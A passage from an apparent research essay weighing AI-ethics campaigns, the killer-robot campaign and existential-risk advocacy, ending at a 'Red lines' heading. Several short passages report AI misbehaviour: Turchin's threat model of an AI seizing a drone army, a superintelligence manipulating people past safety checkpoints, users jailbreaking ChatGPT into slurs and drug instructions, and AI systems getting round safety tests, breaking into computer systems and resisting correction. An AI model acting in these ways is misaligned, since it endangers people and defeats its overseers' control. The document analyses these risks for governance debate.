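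Turchin estimated the cost of building one drone for each person in a world of ten billion. Small drones with cameras then sold for about $30, so the total would be $300 billion, not counting the cost of delivering them or getting them past defences. He took $100 billion as the most that a superpower would spend on such a weapon, so each drone could cost no more than $10. Mass production might bring the price close to $1. To cause extinction, the drones would also need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres and a way through the defences, and somebody would have to turn them on civilians, whether deliberately, through a mistaken command or by hacking. Cheap, self-navigating drones would also have to arrive at least several years before superintelligence. Turchin put the chance of extinction by drones alone at about 1%, and thought it much more likely that they would add to the damage of a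 world war.

The condition about timing has become harder to meet because forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2018, which strengthens the case that the film was a distraction. But Turchin also thought that drones could make an AI takeover easier. A superintelligence might be able to invent its own weapons, but a less capable system could seize an army that already existed. The program that turned such an army on humanity could be very short, since it would only have to find a person, kill them and repeat. If so, a large stock of autonomous weapons lowers the level of intelligence at which AI becomes dangerous, and limiting them would be part of the work on catastrophic risk.

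We can't tell from this whether the film distracted anyone. It had several million views, and some viewers may never have thought about dangerous AI before. Aguirre said FLI meant it to be speculative and to raise awareness, and compared it to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Researchers could show *Slaughterbots* to half of a group of volunteers and then ask everyone how much they worry about AI that escapes human control. The complaint would be right if those who had seen it worried less, or if FLI's donors and staff had moved from work on AGI to work on weapons.

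### A diluted message

The remaining argument is about terminology. David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people who worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their subject respectable by widening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The attempt partly worked. He recalls that a fellow research director at the institute was happy to call himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher, a label others had promoted to stop the original subject from being diluted.

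The meaning of "safety" then widened further, as companies made racial and gender bias a major target of their early safety work on language models and trained chatbots not to say offensive things. Someone who first encountered the term when a chatbot refused to tell a joke could easily conclude that AI safety was about keeping chatbots polite. Some people concerned about extinction worried that anyone who found those refusals overbearing or politically biased would also dismiss warnings about extinction. Krueger reports that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry later did treat AI safety as a form of "wokeness".

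Many researchers had meanwhile moved to "alignment" as a more specific term, but companies began to use that too, for training a chatbot to follow instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky then campaigned to replace both words with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which made the subject clear. A March post on the website of his institute (MIRI, 2023) used the new term and put "alignment" in brackets to explain it. The term did not spread widely. Some researchers would not use it because they were unsure that a badly aligned AI would kill literally everyone, and critics complained that the movement no longer had a name its own members accepted.

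AI ethics campaigners are only partly to blame for this. They gave companies reasons to reduce bias and offensive output, but the companies decided to call the result "safety", and existential-risk advocates had already stretched the word. "Alignment" never had a single strict meaning either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used "value alignment" for matching an AI's goals to human values in general, which covers much more than preventing extinction. Krueger dislikes the confusion but does not think it has done very much damage to the discussion of AI safety overall.

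Existential-risk advocates can also dilute their message by choosing to talk about milder risks. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, criticises this in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner where he had encouraged people to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest statement anyone made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, which the official thought could begin within three years.

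Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. By his account, the first drafts had very weak enforcement powers, the legislature removed even those, and what remained more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. A friend who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that national politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and thought the bill had encouraged them to. He thought the request for annual reports looked "fishy" because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to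 ask for so little.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of his essay, Soares lists further drawbacks of leading with a milder harm. It takes up time that could have gone to the main danger, and it confuses listeners trying to understand the situation. It can also make enemies of people who agree about the risk of extinction but dislike the milder proposal. An advocate who has spent a year talking to a legislator only about AI and biological weapons may exasperate them by coming back to say that superintelligence will kill everyone.

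Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed about the bill. He argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He could not think of any opponent whom a stronger bill would have won over, least of all the companies and investors that lobbied against it. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he warned that this memory might be hindsight. Shlegeris also attributed the growing openness in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares thought that blunt advocates deserved much of the credit, and said that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023.

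Soares's best evidence for bluntness is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, and those in Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. Soares reports that the endorsements surprised his friend from SB 1047, who still pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Endorsing a book is also much easier than voting for a law.

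Soares's examples of a milder message are mostly about weapons and terrorism, not biased algorithms or lost jobs, so they do not directly show that campaigns on present harms hindered work on catastrophic risk. They would show this only if those campaigns had led advocates to think that only milder concerns were respectable. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view, that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may be what gets existential risk discussed. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, says there that people who raise these worries are describing what they feel now, and may still believe in Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. But PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, tried to recruit artists through their anger about copyright and had almost no success.

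An experiment could test the two messages by giving legislative staff the same proposal with a warning about extinction, a warning about bias or jobs, or the milder warning followed by the extinction warning a few weeks later. Soares would expect the extinction warning alone to win more support, and the delayed warning to make people suspicious. Another experiment could test the complaint about the word "safety" by comparing people who had learned to associate it with bias and offensive jokes to people who had never heard it used that way. If diluting the word's meaning did harm, the first group should be less willing to support an "AI safety" bill about extinction, and the gap should shrink when the bill used another name.

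## The view that the two causes compete

The test so far has been whether campaigns on present harms helped or hindered work on extinction risk. Many people in AI ethics reject that test. They study wrongful arrests and biased hiring because these hurt people, not as practice for something bigger. They complain that talk of extinction has drawn attention, money and political will away from harms that AI already causes.

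The complaint grew loud in spring 2023. FLI published its pause letter in March. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many leading researchers and company heads signed it. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected some of the angry replies. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality, corrupting information and using up natural resources. The linguist Emily Bender denied that people worried about extinction were natural allies of those worried about present harms. She saw them as powerful latecomers who ignored years of work by AI's critics. Baum had hoped that concern about present harms would grow into concern about the distant future, but Bender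 did not see her work as a first step towards that.

Some of these complaints are about effects, which researchers could in principle measure. Others are about motives or whose suffering should come first, and counting headlines couldn't settle those.

### Limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, gave the fullest account of how the distraction might work. It starts from the fact that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention gathers on a few subjects. They argue that extinction has an unfair advantage in this competition. If somebody counts it as an infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every ordinary harm, much as Pascal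 argued that any chance of hell was reason enough to believe in God. We don't treat other risks like this. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on the danger because they think it unlikely and have climate change to deal with.

Richards and colleagues also worried that governments would write the wrong rules. A limit on publishing AI models and their training data might help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI harder for outsiders to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent. Such rules could do this harm even if everyone had unlimited attention. Richards and colleagues objected to making extinction a global priority, but they did not want research on it to stop, and they thought some of that research, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, would be useful immediately.

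Their claim most relevant to the earlier campaigns is that putting existential risk first may make known harms harder to deal with, but "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone cannot support this asymmetry, because either cause could draw attention away from the other. But Richards and colleagues also think that an AI could destroy humanity only after passing several checkpoints at which people could stop it, such as gaining control of weapons or of a fully automated economy, and that work on present problems protects some of these checkpoints. For example, people who learn to resist AI-assisted scams would also be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. So although they think extinction very unlikely, they end up close to Baum's view that work on present harms helps with catastrophic risk.

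Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that the later checkpoints would hold. A superintelligence would by definition outdo people at planning and persuasion, so it might get resources without anyone knowingly handing them over. They also examine the idea that AI disasters come from ordinary human failings, such as carelessness and greed, which we already have reason to correct. They reply that somebody may have to study the disasters to find out which failings matter. If they are right, work on present harms can reduce catastrophic risk but cannot replace work aimed at it.

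Swoboda and colleagues also examined each of the four effects that supporters of the distraction argument attribute to extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives who want to regulate themselves, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk of extinction. Politicians had not abandoned present harms either. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed SB 1047.

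They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported but granted that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to spend time cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless. One of the authors works at FLI, which has a stake in the answer. Their evidence also doesn't rule out the possibility that attention to present harms grew after 2023 but would have grown more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

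Häggström points out that whether present harms lose attention to extinction risk depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose journalists write 100 stories a year about the dangers of AI, 80 of them on present harms. Then extinction becomes news, and the share on present harms falls to half. If the total stays at 100, present harms lose 30 stories, but if it rises to 200, they gain 20 despite their smaller share. The same arithmetic applies to how campaigns on bias and killer robots affected attention to extinction risk.

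### Who gains from talk of extinction

Another argument for this view is that talk of extinction benefits the companies that build AI. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, compares these companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies took a new approach by talking up enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies seem like the only people able to handle the technology.

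Kayser-Bril points out that executives such as Elon Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe one. He also notes that an official American document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, however, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the May statement. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States, and by his account she pushed a few months afterwards to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. He thinks the companies probably saw an opportunity and took it, without any secret plan. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, was less charitable in 2023, when she called the May statement an open attempt to interfere with regulation.

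A campaign's motive does not determine its effect, and even a sincere campaign can do damage. Richards and colleagues thought that most researchers who raised the alarm meant it and had not considered the consequences. Internal company messages might show what executives wanted, but counts of articles about bias before and after May 2023 would not. The effect on the AI Act is easier to investigate, but the order of events is not enough to prove it, since von der Leyen might have wanted a weaker law anyway to help European companies compete. Records of officials using the extinction argument to justify dropping a rule about discrimination would be much better evidence.

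Industry was also divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, dismissed many of the predictions as speculative and wanted people to concentrate on current problems. Senior people at two of the largest companies would have had little reason to argue against extinction talk if it were so plainly good for business. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. Swoboda and colleagues also take this as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of danger, but that does not quite follow, because a company might welcome vague talk about future machines while trying to suppress specific complaints about its own products.

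### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, object to the ideas behind AGI as well as to the companies building it. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping movements, most of which expect technology to transform humanity. They set out the argument in a 2024 paper, and *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises it.

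Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements to transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. They find the same preoccupation with IQ and the same discriminatory attitudes in today's movements. Believers expect either paradise or doom from AGI, and billionaires among them have given tens of billions of dollars to the cause. Gebru and Torres therefore see hope for AGI and fear of it as parts of one project, and think both help to get it built. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that introduces the paper, accuses the movement of using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

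Part of this argument is about engineering rather than history. Nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, because nobody has said what it should and should not be used for. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates the term AGI to 1997, when it was used to contrast with "expert systems", programs that followed rules in one narrow field. Gebru and Torres want developers to go back to building systems with a defined purpose, and an AI safety researcher could agree with that while rejecting everything they say about eugenics.

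The claim about ancestry is the weakest part. A historian can check it, but even if correct, it has no bearing on whether a machine could escape human control. The claim that fear of AGI helped fund AGI is more serious and can be tested. Open Philanthropy's gift to OpenAI is the obvious case, although people still disagree about whether it made any difference. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement and kept racing, and that until recently people in AI safety hardly dared to propose slowing down.

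Häggström otherwise thinks the paper inflames the quarrel, and accuses it of misleading quotation. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had said that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres left out that last clause. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want to slow AI down and the investor Marc Andreessen, who fears regulation more than he fears AI, so it is little help in predicting who would support a law on AI.

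Häggström also speculates, by his own description, about motives. He suggests that critics joked about the *Terminator* films until they believed the jokes, and that people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to grasp a danger that would kill everybody. This has the same defect as the argument from eugenics, since explaining why opponents hold a view doesn't show that the view is wrong.

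### People whom AI already harms

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing bias in facial recognition, makes a moral case that depends much less on anyone's motives. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023) lists systems that wrongly identify people as criminal suspects, robots used for policing, and self-driving cars that fail to detect pedestrians. She told Strickland, in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, that the existential risk she worries about is being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She said AI can kill people slowly by helping to deny them health care, housing or work. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* adds deepfake pornography and defamation to the list.

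Buolamwini also wants to keep AI out of weapons, but because the weapons are lethal, not because she expects a superintelligence. In a passage that AIPressRoom reposted, she recommends the ban that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long sought. So someone can fully support the weapons campaign without being interested in Aguirre's idea of it as a rehearsal. She adds that companies that claim to fear their tools could end humanity can easily prove it by not releasing them.

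Her factual claim is that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' time from the existing ones. Her moral claim is that people AI is hurting now should not have to wait. If coverage of biased algorithms turned out to have doubled since 2023, that would count against the factual claim, but a man arrested because of a faulty match could still reasonably ask why his case was not the priority. Häggström's observation that the complaints come mostly from one side is a fair reply to any accusation of hostility, but a funder can give one group of people lower priority without saying so.

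### AlgorithmWatch in 2025

In 2023 several critics rejected the idea of existential risk from AI. Bryson called it a fantasy, and Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the industry, called it a ghost story. AlgorithmWatch later took a more moderate position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes both current risks and long-term risks from powerful AI seriously. They reject AGI as the sole focus because existing models already need governing, and because treating AGI as inevitable takes away the public's choice about whether anyone should build it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar complaint about science, arguing that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so the goal has produced controversy instead of common aims.

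Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this breaks down when one side multiplies probabilities by the number of people who might ever live. On that method, a 1% chance of saving a trillion future people is worth as much as certainly saving ten billion, more than everyone alive today, so no present injustice can compete. They object that the 1% is only an opinion, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on, and that a large benefit elsewhere cannot make up for a violation of basic rights.

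Loi and colleagues also argue that neglecting present harms might itself be catastrophic. Violations of human rights can wear down democracy, and a damaged democracy may be unable to cooperate with others against an existential threat. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists overlook it because it is harder to model. If they are right, AI ethics reduces catastrophic risk by protecting the institutions that would have to respond to such threats. They admit that their charge of bias needs empirical research. Each step in their argument about democracy would need it too.

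This was not steady progress towards agreement. Kayser-Bril published his comparison with tobacco seven months after the position paper, for the same organisation, and wrote that executives' warnings relied more on popular films than on facts.

### Disagreement about how likely it is

The case for AI safety does not depend on counting future generations, so the objection to counting them damages it less than it seems to. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public, because it seems roundabout to him when everyone now alive could die within years. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and few present harms come close. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, which is comparable to many present harms. People who think rights cannot be traded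 against numbers may object to both calculations, but most people's priorities will depend heavily on which probability they believe.

This is probably why the dispute over distraction is so hard to settle. People who think extinction is a fantasy will see any attention to it as wasted, even if coverage of bias is growing, while those who think it likely will see the complaint as a demand to ignore an emergency. Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing methods from corporate risk management, which routinely handles likely small harms alongside unlikely enormous ones. Sensible directors of a chemical company, for example, plan to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may be impossible. They may also decide to tolerate a risk for now after assessing it. Sætra and Danaher recognise that this approach will not satisfy everyone. Some critics regard the choice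 of which risks to measure as political from the start, and would refuse to assess risks with people whose agenda they distrust.

Others argue that the causes complement each other, so nobody needs to agree on the probability of catastrophe. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed in December 2022 that users were getting ChatGPT to produce racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine, both of which its makers had tried to prevent. Alexander argues that people who want less racist AI and people who fear murderous AI face the same problem, because companies do not know how to control what they build. *We are fighting a shared battle* extends the point to politics, arguing that the two groups should form a wide coalition because the remedies for both kinds of harm are broadly the same.

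The research literature supports this in part. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. But they often have different goals when they study the same topic. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that someone who was denied a loan can act on, while a safety researcher wants to see inside a model well enough to monitor it, so a tool built for one purpose may be no use for the other.

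The same study contains a rare measurement that may help show whether ethics research influenced safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into numbers, so that papers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Over the years, the safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper, while the ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way. Safety researchers may have learned from ethics researchers, but they may also have started writing about the same chatbots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that AI writing tools could be making all papers sound alike.

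Some people in the catastrophic-risk community had their own reasons to want better relations. One of them warned colleagues in 2023 that the campaign might have succeeded too early. If AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and the harms that AI ethics researchers had predicted, but no catastrophe. Leaders who had staked their reputations on the warnings would look foolish, perhaps just as the real danger was beginning, and would be harder to persuade a second time. The writer advised colleagues to be open about the uncertainty and to avoid antagonising AI ethics researchers, because they might well appear to have been right. Readers replied that AI would keep doing startling things, so nobody would think the alarm had been silly. Rapid progress since then supports the readers' view, though the warning remains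 relevant as long as campaigners attach dates to a catastrophe that may come later or not at all.

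## Did the killer-robot campaign set a precedent for governing advanced AI?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and campaigners have more recently asked governments for international limits on the most powerful AI systems, so we can look for what the later effort took from the earlier one. If Aguirre was right to call the weapons talks a dry run for AGI, people working on AGI should by now be using something from those talks. Similar wording would not prove this, because two groups worried about machines acting without people could easily choose similar words independently.

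### Stuart Russell's education in arms control

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts how Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013 to ask for his support. He had spent more than a decade working on ways to verify the nuclear test ban treaty, but the email puzzled him. Human Rights Watch had always investigated atrocities by people, and now it was warning that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns. He suggested starting with a professional code forbidding computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans, which he thought any normal person would accept. He soon found that the merits of an argument mattered little to diplomats and could even hurt his cause.

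Russell came to think that the emphasis on accidental killing was a strategic mistake. It allowed American and British delegates to reply that automated targeting would be more accurate and so would protect civilians. Russell thought this reply assumed that armies would use the new weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If a more accurate weapon killed half as many civilians per strike but was so cheap that armies struck three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half.

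Russell addressed the CCW, the UN forum in Geneva, in 2015. He explained autonomy by comparing it to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but it chooses the moves, often in positions that nobody has seen before. He also discussed how soon anyone could build autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners were talking about 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Russell pointed out that a weapon is in one way easier to build than a self-driving car, because an army can tolerate one that works 80% of the time and send three if it needs more certainty. If the failures are independent, all three will fail less than 1% of the time.

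Russell doubted that moral arguments would move governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to self-interest. Like Aguirre after him, he warned that tiny armed drones could become cheap weapons of mass destruction, since one person could release a million of them at once. An attack could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing a threshold as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon. The weapons therefore threatened every country, including the strongest.

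The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspects they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who might develop such weapons. He still hoped they would change their minds, because their governments had once accepted a similar argument about biological weapons. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less safe and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped start the negotiations that produced a treaty.

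This argument may be hard to reuse for AGI. It works on a superpower because a cheap weapon would help weaker countries catch up, but the most advanced AI is expensive to develop and so favours rich countries. To be persuaded, their governments would have to believe either that other countries could soon copy it cheaply or that nobody could control it.

Russell and his allies next tried to show that AI researchers were on their side, announcing an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers signed it, along with nearly 27,000 other people. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is mostly about an arms race. The signatories feared that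 autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for warlords and terrorists. They also had a professional reason to object, since a public backlash against AI weapons might deprive society of the benefits of other AI.

The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* came from the same group. Russell wanted it because newspapers kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator, which made people think the danger was science fiction or came from conscious machines that hated humans. FLI paid for the film, which premiered at the CCW that November, and stills from it gradually replaced the Terminator pictures. Russell says many of his AI colleagues mistook the fictional arms dealer's sales pitch for a real one, but that Russia's ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25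 or 30 years.

A Turkish manufacturer had already revealed a drone called the Kargu earlier that year. According to a UN report that Russell cites, Kargus hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The ambassador's forecast had held for about three years. This complicates Baum's case for valuing the campaign as practice in stopping a dangerous technology before anyone used it. The campaigners warned early and had the support of leading scientists, but governments still did not act in time. People who warn about superintelligence are also told that their concern is science fiction, and the weapons campaign suggests that they can be right about the technology and still not get a treaty.

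In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They considered banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. Russia arranged a similar agreement in 1868, the St Petersburg Declaration, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. A modern version would ban swarms of tiny anti-personnel drones but let the great powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit, and he disliked conceding that a machine may decide whom to kill. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple.

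### The talks in Geneva

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. They last added one in 2003, on explosives left behind after a war. Members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. When Russell wrote in 2022, 30 countries had declared support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia were together preventing any discussion of a legally binding agreement. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead.

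Support for negotiations has since grown. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states wanted to begin negotiating binding rules, including 70 CCW members, a majority of its membership. Supporters have also used the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. It has passed resolutions on the subject since 2023. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in one of its committees to ask the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

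The CCW's group of experts had finished three years of work in September. Their report gave an agreed description of autonomous weapons and affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch complains that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening the text. The final version does not mention the design and development of weapons, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also leaves out ethics and covers only the laws of war rather than all international law.

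Those deletions removed much of what negotiators on advanced AI could have reused. Rules about when a soldier may fire have little relevance to the work of an AI company's laboratory. A shared standard for how predictable a system must be before anyone relies on it, or for tracing why it acted as it did, would have applied to both weapons and advanced AI. So would experience of regulating a system during its development, when people worried about loss of control most want governments to step in.

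The CCW's members met in November to decide what to do next. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Most members supported something of this kind early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was then weakened a few words at a time. By Thursday evening somebody had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

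On 21 November the members approved a two-year mandate for the experts to "elaborate" an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia objected that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold reported in October that both countries had already made clear they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

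The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC (2026)). Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged governments to take the issue to another forum. The experts might still produce a binding protocol by the end of 2028, but the United States or Russia could veto it.

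The result so far is poor by Aguirre's own standard, which was practice in reaching agreement between rival military powers. The United States and Russia are rivals, but here they were on the same side, against most of the other members. The dispute also doesn't resemble the bargain that people worried about AGI most want, which is between the United States and China. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, point to a 2024 agreement, reached directly by the leaders of those two countries, that humans and not AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. That short agreement may be more useful practice for bargaining between the leading AI powers than ten years of talks in Geneva.

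Campaigners could now help willing countries write a treaty without the great powers, as happened with landmines. Russell thought in 2022 that the diplomacy would inevitably move to the General Assembly, which had adopted the nuclear test ban in 1996 after a consensus-based body failed to make progress. Such a treaty might pressure countries that refused to join. It would be a weaker model for governing AGI, because an agreement that left out the countries where the leading companies work would not restrain those companies.

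### People and open letters

The easiest link to trace between the weapons campaign and later work on advanced AI is the people involved. Russell and Tegmark, two of the scientists who worked hardest against autonomous weapons, both signed the Global Call, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", or prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, was one of the call's organisers.

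The weapons campaign may not have led these people to work on advanced AI. Tegmark and Tallinn had helped found FLI, and Musk had funded it, before all three supported the letter on weapons. They already cared about existential risk when they helped the weapons campaign. Russell's case is less clear. He joined through Human Rights Watch and says he slowly learned to find his way around diplomacy. That experience may well help his work on advanced AI, but it would support Aguirre's claim only if it changed what later campaigners did.

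Disarmament groups have mostly not joined the effort to govern advanced AI. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Stop Killer Robots is listed as a signatory on the Global Call's website, though a New Zealand peace group, Peace Movement Aotearoa, is. The individual signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. He has experience with a treaty that has inspectors, which the talks on autonomous weapons have never produced.

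FLI also kept using open letters. In 2015 it hosted the weapons letter, checked the signatures and managed the list. In March 2023 it published its pause letter. The first letter drew about 34,000 signatures and the second about 32,000. FLI had plainly learned how to run a large petition, and some of the practical work on the weapons letter probably made the pause letter easier.

But FLI did not get the idea of an open letter from the weapons campaign. It had published one on AI research priorities in January 2015, six months before the one on weapons, and scientists had been writing to governments about dangerous technologies for decades, as the biologists did in 1966. The requests were also different, since the pause letter's signatories wanted a few companies to stop some of their work for six months, while those who signed the weapons letter wanted states to agree on a permanent ban.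 FLI could have written much the same pause letter without the campaign against killer robots.

### Meaningful human control

The 2015 letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" rules out merely pressing "confirm". The idea has lasted. The experts' report of September 2026 affirmed the need for human control, and three days after the November conference Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross committee, raised it at the UN Security Council. Spoljaric (2026) argued in *ICRC president* that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. The principle does not yet have the force of a new treaty, but diplomats from countries that disagree on most other issues have accepted at least some of the language.

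Later appeals about advanced AI use similar language. The organisers of the Global Call warn that it will become harder "to exert meaningful human control" over AI systems in the coming years. In September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

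The leaders mentioned AI systems getting round safety tests and breaking into real computer systems, which would have been reason enough to ask for human control even if the CCW had never met. They did not mention autonomous weapons or the talks about them. The organisers of the Global Call do give a source for one of their proposals on control, the "termination principle" that nobody should develop an AI system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of it. They credit it to the Universal Guidelines for AI, a general document from 2018 that dozens of civil society organisations supported, and not to the weapons campaign.

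The two groups also need control to mean different things. A commander can in principle look at each target and decide whether to attack. An AI agent writing software may take thousands of steps in an hour, and nobody can approve them all, so control has to mean being able to notice that something is wrong and stop or correct the system, even if it tries to avoid correction. Diplomats in Geneva have spent years on how much a person must know before using force. Someone could adapt that work to a company's decision to release a model, for example by asking what its managers must understand first, but it would not cover how to keep control of the model afterwards.

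### Red lines

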